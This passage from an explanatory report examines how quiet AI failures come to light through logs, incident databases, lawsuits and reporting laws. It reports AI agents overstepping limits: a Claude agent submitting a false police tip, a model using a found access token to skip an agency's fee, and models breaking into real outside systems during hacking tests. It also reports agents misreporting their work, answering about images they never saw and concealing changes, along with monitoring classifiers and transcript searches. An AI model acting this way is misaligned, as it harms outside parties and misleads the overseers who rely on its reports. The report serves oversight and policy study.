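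Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. The company thinks Claude was producing example content for the task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, which fits with its leaving the name and contact fields empty. The police would have had the same false information to deal with whatever Claude intended.

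The tip ended up among the website's spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as it had finished its technical review. It published its account on 9 October.

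For those 72 days both organisations had a record of the failure. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records once they knew to look. Even if an officer had read it in July, it would have looked like an anonymous message from a member of the public, and police presumably receive false tips from people too. Only Anthropic could connect it to Claude. A Reuters report, carried by KSL as *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*, describes this as the first known case of an AI agent apparently trying to give the authorities a bogus tip. There could easily have been earlier cases that no developer has found.

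This happened in Anthropic's own testing, so it isn't strictly a failure of a deployed system. But the website was real, customers could use the model, and a customer's agent with equally loose instructions might do the same thing. The customer would then have to check what the agent had submitted, and many people use agents so that they don't have to watch every step.

In another case Anthropic disclosed, a researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the required fee. The researcher could have received useful data and seen nothing wrong, while the agency lost a payment it didn't know it was owed. Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases minimal. It calls most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead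 of stopping.

### Searching the logs

Agents usually leave detailed transcripts, which should make their failures easier to find than a slow change in someone's opinions. But someone has to search the relevant transcripts and know what to look for.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss a serious failure. During tests of its hacking ability, Claude believed the evaluators' statement that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In several cases it broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents on 30 July 2026. The AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts had missed some, which Anthropic came across in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.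 These contained a fourth incident, from January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first selected the 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Reading those at one minute each would have taken a person more than 75 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

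When Anthropic published that result on 9 September, the Philadelphia tip was already more than seven weeks old. The earlier search may not have included the tip's transcript, or may have passed over it because a false tip is much less serious than a break-in. Either way, finding no further break-ins, even in an enormous search, is weak evidence about false tips.

People can examine a small set of runs in full, which can reveal more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise without the usual safeguards. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is far too high to apply to ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few people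 ask for hacking.

Developers can also try to stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier wouldn't necessarily have stopped the tip, because that task involved browsing real websites.

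After discovering the tip and the related cases, Anthropic built tools that blocked all of them in tests. Because Anthropic already knew about these cases, the result doesn't show how well the tools would catch a new kind of action. The company seems to recognise this, as it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

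### Work that an agent only claims to have done

Users see an agent's final report on its work, but if the report is false, they may have no reason to doubt it. Suppose an agent says it checked all 40 references in a document when it checked only ten. The user would have to check the references themselves to find out, which is the work they used the agent to avoid.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) classed 4.8% of answers from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive in a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. Deceptive answers misrepresent what the model did or how it reasoned. This covers more than false claims to have completed a task, so the share of answers making such claims was probably lower. Users probably reported only a small share of the deceptive answers.

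OpenAI also asked the models questions about images it had removed, so it knew for certain that they had nothing to look at. The older model still answered confidently about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. A user who didn't know that their chart had failed to upload might well have believed such an answer.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives a much lower figure from Anthropic's monitoring of that model. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (one in 500,000). The rate for GPT-5 is about 10,000 times as high. The models differ, but most of a gap that large probably comes from differences in definitions and monitoring. "Clearly dishonest" behaviour is a narrower category than misrepresentation of any kind, and an agent may produce many completions in one task, most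 of which make no claim about finished work. Neither figure is a direct count of false claims of completed work, which would require comparing each claim with the log of what the agent did.

Lists of known incidents can't provide that count either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* combines cheating that METR found in its own evaluations, two incidents that companies shared anonymously, and 24 from public sources. METR believes most of the 24 occurred in real use. Of the 24, 21 came from Anthropic's recent system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, so the number of public incidents depends heavily on what these two companies chose to disclose.

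A model might also hide a failure deliberately. Anthropic has studied simulated cases in which agents altered records, concealed a change to a program's code or mislabelled a transcript. Such concealment would defeat any check that relies on the agent's own account, so the useful records are those the agent can't change.

### Where the path to repair breaks

The table shows the step of the feedback path at which each quiet kind of failure usually stops. For contrast, the last row shows a kind of failure whose structure makes it loud.

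| Kind of failure | Step that breaks | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | Noticing: each person sees only their own decision | Matched applications that differ only in name; comparison of decisions across groups |
| Slow change in the user | Noticing: there is no moment at which it happens | Random assignment, a group without the AI and months of follow-up; tests of skill without the AI |
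| Harm to people outside the conversation | Attribution: the injured person doesn't know an AI was involved | A duty to tell those affected; records of when organisations used AI |
| Unobserved actions by agents | Noticing: nobody is watching | Searches of complete transcripts; checks before an agent acts on an outside system |
| False claims of completed work | Noticing: the user would have to redo the work | Comparison of the agent's claims with its action log |
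| Deliberate concealment | Noticing: the agent's own account is misleading | Records that the agent can't alter |
| Flattery and other failures that users like | Noticing: the user takes the failure for good service | Sycophancy tests; asking users again after showing them which answers flattered them |
| Answers that users can't judge | Noticing: a wrong answer looks like a right one | Expert review against criteria set in advance |
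| Contrast: plainly absurd answers on a public page | None before the report reaches the developer | One screenshot that others can reproduce |

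## Do incident databases, lawsuits and reporting laws bring private failures to light?

Most of the records that could reveal a private failure belong to the developer or to the organisation using the system. Outsiders can collect news stories about failures, sue for records, or press a legislature to require reports. These methods have exposed some private failures, usually months late and usually after someone had died or been badly hurt.

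### How a case gets into a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on contributors to send in news articles and sometimes court filings or social media posts. Its editors group items that describe the same event into one incident. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit a case because they happened to read about it. So for a failure to reach the database, a journalist generally has to hear of it and write about it, usually in English, and then one of a fairly small group of people has to see the article.

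The OECD's monitor finds AI incidents and hazards in the news automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (where AI led to harm), hazards (where it could have) and unrelated news. Between 10 and 30 events a day end up in the monitor.

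The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same event may become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, only three individual cases remained. Most of the matching entries concerned physical self-harm or the lawsuits that followed it, so these conversations appeared in the monitor only after the harm had become public in some other way.

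News coverage is also very uneven. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news archives and existing incident collections, groups about 265,000 reports into 54,386 incidents. That averages just under five reports per incident, but most incidents got little coverage and a few got an enormous amount.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* shows how this selection can affect the data on a whole subject. Of its 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of them, a third of the total, while addiction and compulsive use account for 79. A parent can find a fake nude photograph circulating at a school and show it to the police, but a child's gradually increasing dependence on a chatbot leaves no comparable evidence.

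The researchers say this ranking describes what surfaces in public reporting, and that slow harms are probably under-counted. They had no other source to compare with, so they can't say by how much. Every account in their collection came through a third party, such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator, rather than directly from a child.

### What the records can still teach

The AIID's founders modelled it on aviation, where investigators publish detailed findings that other companies can use. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 962 AIID incidents and reports that the database has largely failed to provide such findings, because news stories rarely contain enough technical detail. In 2023 the editors began tagging responses from the companies involved, which might have filled the gap. They tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents, but 97% of the reports did not meet the database's own definition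 of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators instead. In the few official responses, companies promised to learn from the failure but did not explain what they had learned.

The researchers argue that the database is more useful as a record of how people and institutions react. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay insulted users, the company published a blog post. When another Microsoft failure harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month. Incidents that nobody could trace to a company, mostly involving deepfakes, drew some of the strongest demands for new laws. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, the reports covered the responses of parents, the school, the police and legislators in enough detail for readers to follow how one led to another.

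These comparisons involve few cases, all of them failures that somebody had already made public, but they suggest that knowing who was responsible is not enough to make a company respond. Incidents in which the same company had built and deployed the system were less likely than others to have a tagged response. Where a public body had used the system, most responses came through existing institutions such as the courts.

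### Why the number of recorded incidents rises

Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for 2025 had already passed the 2024 figure by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny. The number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities:

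recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If all three double, the database records eight times as many incidents, even though each use is only twice as harmful. The count can also fall without any improvement in safety. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute the AIID's dip in 2022 to the database taking in fewer reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public attention inflates the count, while familiarity reduces it because journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

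Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of these failures therefore grew by about two thirds, while their share of the conversations fell from 60% to about a third.

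Both shares are probably too high, because they rest on OpenAI's scores for deliberately difficult test conversations. The trend is more believable, though Mengesha and colleagues calculate only a 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell. Individual cases in the AIID tripled over the same period, from two to six. If harm grew by two thirds, the share of cases recorded nearly doubled, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

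Driverless cars allow a better test, because California makes companies that test them report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's incidents from 2019 to early 2025. In any one month, the state received up to 22 reports and the AIID recorded at most four incidents. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

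The comparison is inexact because the AIID series also included Tesla crashes with a human supervising and some incidents outside California. But car crashes are physical events on public roads, and the press follows driverless cars closely. A database that tracks them this poorly is unlikely to track failures in private conversations any better.

Looking at shares of news coverage instead of totals doesn't solve the problem, because a theme's share can shrink while the harm grows if coverage of another subject grows faster. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a shrinking share and some come and go. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the same monitor, reported that incidents are increasing but remain a stable proportion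 of all AI news events. That stable proportion can't show whether AI has become more dangerous to use, because the number of news events is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

### Lawsuits and private records

A lawsuit can reveal information that an incident database cannot. The person suing may publish the records they have in the complaint, and a court can then order the company to hand over its documents.

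Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI on 26 August, four and a half months after his death.

Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If the figures are right, warning signs were accumulating in OpenAI's data more than eight months before the public heard about them.

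The family filed its complaint before OpenAI had to disclose internal documents, so the complaint could not establish whether any employee had seen a flag. In October the family amended it to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide before Adam's death.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use. It also said the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Both sides' descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still give dangerous replies. Neither side's figures show whether ChatGPT caused his death, and no court had ruled on that by the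 end of 2025.

Allan Brooks and several other users or their families sued OpenAI in November 2025. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported that month. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to what it calls industry-leading protections for different age groups.

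The claims in state lawsuits are also allegations, but a state can argue that a company misled the public, without resting the whole case on one victim. That suits harm spread across many people better than a claim over a single death does. Attorneys general can also often demand documents before they sue.

A case has to meet even stricter conditions to become a private lawsuit than to get press coverage. Somebody has to know that the conversation exists, the harm has to be serious enough to justify the expense, and a lawyer has to think a court might blame the chatbot. Someone who delayed seeing a doctor by a month would seldom meet all three conditions.

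A family that sues can also lose more of its privacy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's memorial, along with any photographs and eulogies.

A lawsuit may also end before anyone tests the evidence. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented personas. His mother sued in October 2024, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that manufacturers of other products have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep defects from the public.

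Courts can order disclosure on a much larger scale. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A random sample of that size could show how often many kinds of failure occur. But the newspaper's lawyers wanted the sample as evidence of copying, and the order did not make the conversations public.

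### What the reporting laws cover

Reporting laws could in principle reveal failures that no victim has noticed, because they place the duty to report on the company. The table compares the main European and American provisions as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk systems, mainly to national regulators | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Most high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 |
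| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
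| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | No incident needed: a yearly count of referrals to crisis services | Operators of companion chatbots, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly | In force since January 2026; reports start on 1 July 2027 |

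In the summer of 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which complicates the start date of Article 73. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. High-risk systems that fall under product safety law follow in August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

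Article 73's reporting duty is in a different chapter from the delayed sections, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which the delayed sections define. The duty will therefore probably have little practical effect until those sections take effect. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, published after legislators had agreed on the delay but before they formally adopted it, also listed incident reporting as part of the high-risk regime.

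The amendment also put one regulator in charge of more systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now exclusively supervises systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office will also receive some of the serious incident reports, which could make patterns easier to see. Mengesha and colleagues had criticised the original Act for sending reports to different authorities without requiring anyone to combine or publish them.

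The American laws on frontier models concern disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This law would not have required a report of Adam Raine's death, even if everything in his parents' complaint is true. The EU rules for general-purpose models could require a report of a similar death in Europe if the company found it reasonably likely that its model had contributed.

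China, by contrast, requires providers of generative AI to set up channels where users can report problems, and to tell the government about illegal content, under a regulation of August 2023 that Wei and Heim describe. A user channel is easier for most people to find than a regulator. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. But a channel depends on users noticing the failure, and Brooks's experience shows that a company can receive a detailed report and do nothing useful with it.

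### A small rise in bad medical advice

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot answers a million questions a day from people whose symptoms need a doctor's attention, and it wrongly reassures 5% of them. An update raises this to 5.5%, so the chatbot wrongly reassures another 5,000 people a day. If one in 1,000 of those people comes to serious harm because they delay seeing a doctor, the update seriously harms about 1,800 people a year.

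Under Article 73, harm to health counts as a serious incident even if the system causes it indirectly, which could include harm from delayed treatment. But the article applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot is not normally one, although a chatbot sold for emergency triage would be. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models whatever people use them for. One patient's injury could be a serious incident under Article 55 if the company learned of it and thought its model had probably contributed.

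The rise itself is harder to fit into either article, because the old version was already wrongly reassuring 50,000 people a day and no injured patient could show that the new version was to blame. A strict regulator might treat the update as a malfunction that indirectly caused serious harm. Even then, the company would have to know that the rate had risen.

SB 53 would not apply because the injuries, though they total far more than 50, don't come from a single incident, and mistaken reassurance is not among the kinds of conduct the law specifies. The RAISE Act uses a similar definition. The figures reported under SB 243 cover referrals for suicidal users, so they would not include a wrongly reassuring answer about chest pain.

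SB 243 is the only one of these laws to require a regular count, and it counts referrals to crisis services. A referral is usually the right response, so the total doesn't measure failures. If referrals rise, the chatbot may have become more careful, more suicidal people may be using it, or its detector may be more sensitive. Conversations in which the chatbot misses the danger completely add nothing to the count. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so a case like his could add 100 referrals to the total without showing that anything had gone wrong. Operators must also describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, which is useful but doesn't show how often the chatbot follows them.

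### What makes companies report

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, medicine and nuclear power. They found that systems usually aim either to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable, and that few do both well. A pilot who expects a fine for reporting a mistake has a reason to keep quiet. The Aviation Safety Reporting System avoids this by sending reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines, and removing details that identify the reporter. It has received more than two million reports since 1975.

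The same design did badly in the rail industry, where only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

Aviation also shows that high reporting rates are possible. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the American authorities, whereas a typical drug-safety system misses about 94% of adverse reactions. A bird strike is sudden and leaves physical evidence for trained professionals to find. An AI agent's break-in to an outside system is somewhat similar once a reviewer finds it in the log, but gradual dependence on a chatbot is more like a drug side effect that goes unreported.

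Near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was hurt, are valuable because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The American laws in the table mostly require reports only after somebody has been hurt, so they would capture very few near misses.

Mandatory reporting can change what companies do. After American states began requiring companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Breach-related complaints fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. Car makers also took advantage of vague definitions, arguing that defects were unrelated to safety. In one case, the company later recalled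 cars for the defect. A company required to report "serious" chatbot failures could easily argue that a failure was not serious.

The more worrying response is for companies to avoid finding out about incidents. Reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its conversations has little to report. Wei and Heim also note that firms may keep fewer records if they fear that someone will use them against the firm in court. The Raine complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's alleged flags. A lawyer could conclude that a company is legally safer with no detector than with one whose warnings nobody reads, though ignoring an obvious danger also carries legal risks.

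### Publishing measured rates

A law could instead require companies to measure how often certain failures occur and publish the result. In the medical example, companies would review random samples of conversations about symptoms from before and after the update, and nobody would have to attribute a particular injury to the chatbot. With about 36,000 conversations from each period, a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 5.5% would be detectable at three standard deviations.

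At five minutes per conversation, people would need 3,000 hours to read each sample. Language models could do most of the reading, with clinicians checking some of their judgements, but a change in the grading model could be mistaken for a change in the chatbot. Doctors would also disagree about borderline answers. Large developers could easily afford such a review for a handful of serious failures. A small company might have too few conversations about symptoms for a useful sample, and could struggle to pay for the review.

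Looking for these failures also intrudes on privacy, because a person or a program has to read conversations about illness, sex or suicide that users thought were private. Event reports expose fewer people but may reveal more about each one, because a useful report includes the details of that person's case. A published rate doesn't need to include any such details, and SB 243 already bars personal information from the yearly reports it requires.

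Companies currently get little credit for voluntarily publishing rates of harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of suicidal planning, and an AIID entry soon recorded the announcement. Mengesha and colleagues counted two harms in the database for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The OpenAI entry and one about harmful chatbot personas accounted for almost all of the rise. As of May 2026 Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, so nobody could add a similar entry for Gemini. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that company disclosures in general have the same bias, because a company that invests in detection finds more incidents and can look worse than one that doesn't.

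A legal duty could remove some of that disadvantage by applying to every large company. To keep firms from searching less thoroughly for failures, the law would have to set the sample size, define failure, and let an outside auditor select the conversations and regrade some of them. Otherwise a company could choose a narrow definition, or a detector that misses most cases, and publish a reassuringly low number. OpenAI's estimates of distress, for example, depend on its own definitions and classifiers.

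Event reports would still be better for rare failures. A sample of 36,000 conversations would almost certainly miss something that happens once in 10 million. Unlike a percentage, the report of a single case can also show how an agent came to send the police a false tip, if it includes the instructions and the log. A published rate covers only failures that somebody thought to define, whereas an event report can reveal a new kind.

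Both would miss some failures that no single incident reveals, such as unequal treatment or a slow change in users. A law would reveal these only if it required a comparison between groups or a follow-up study.
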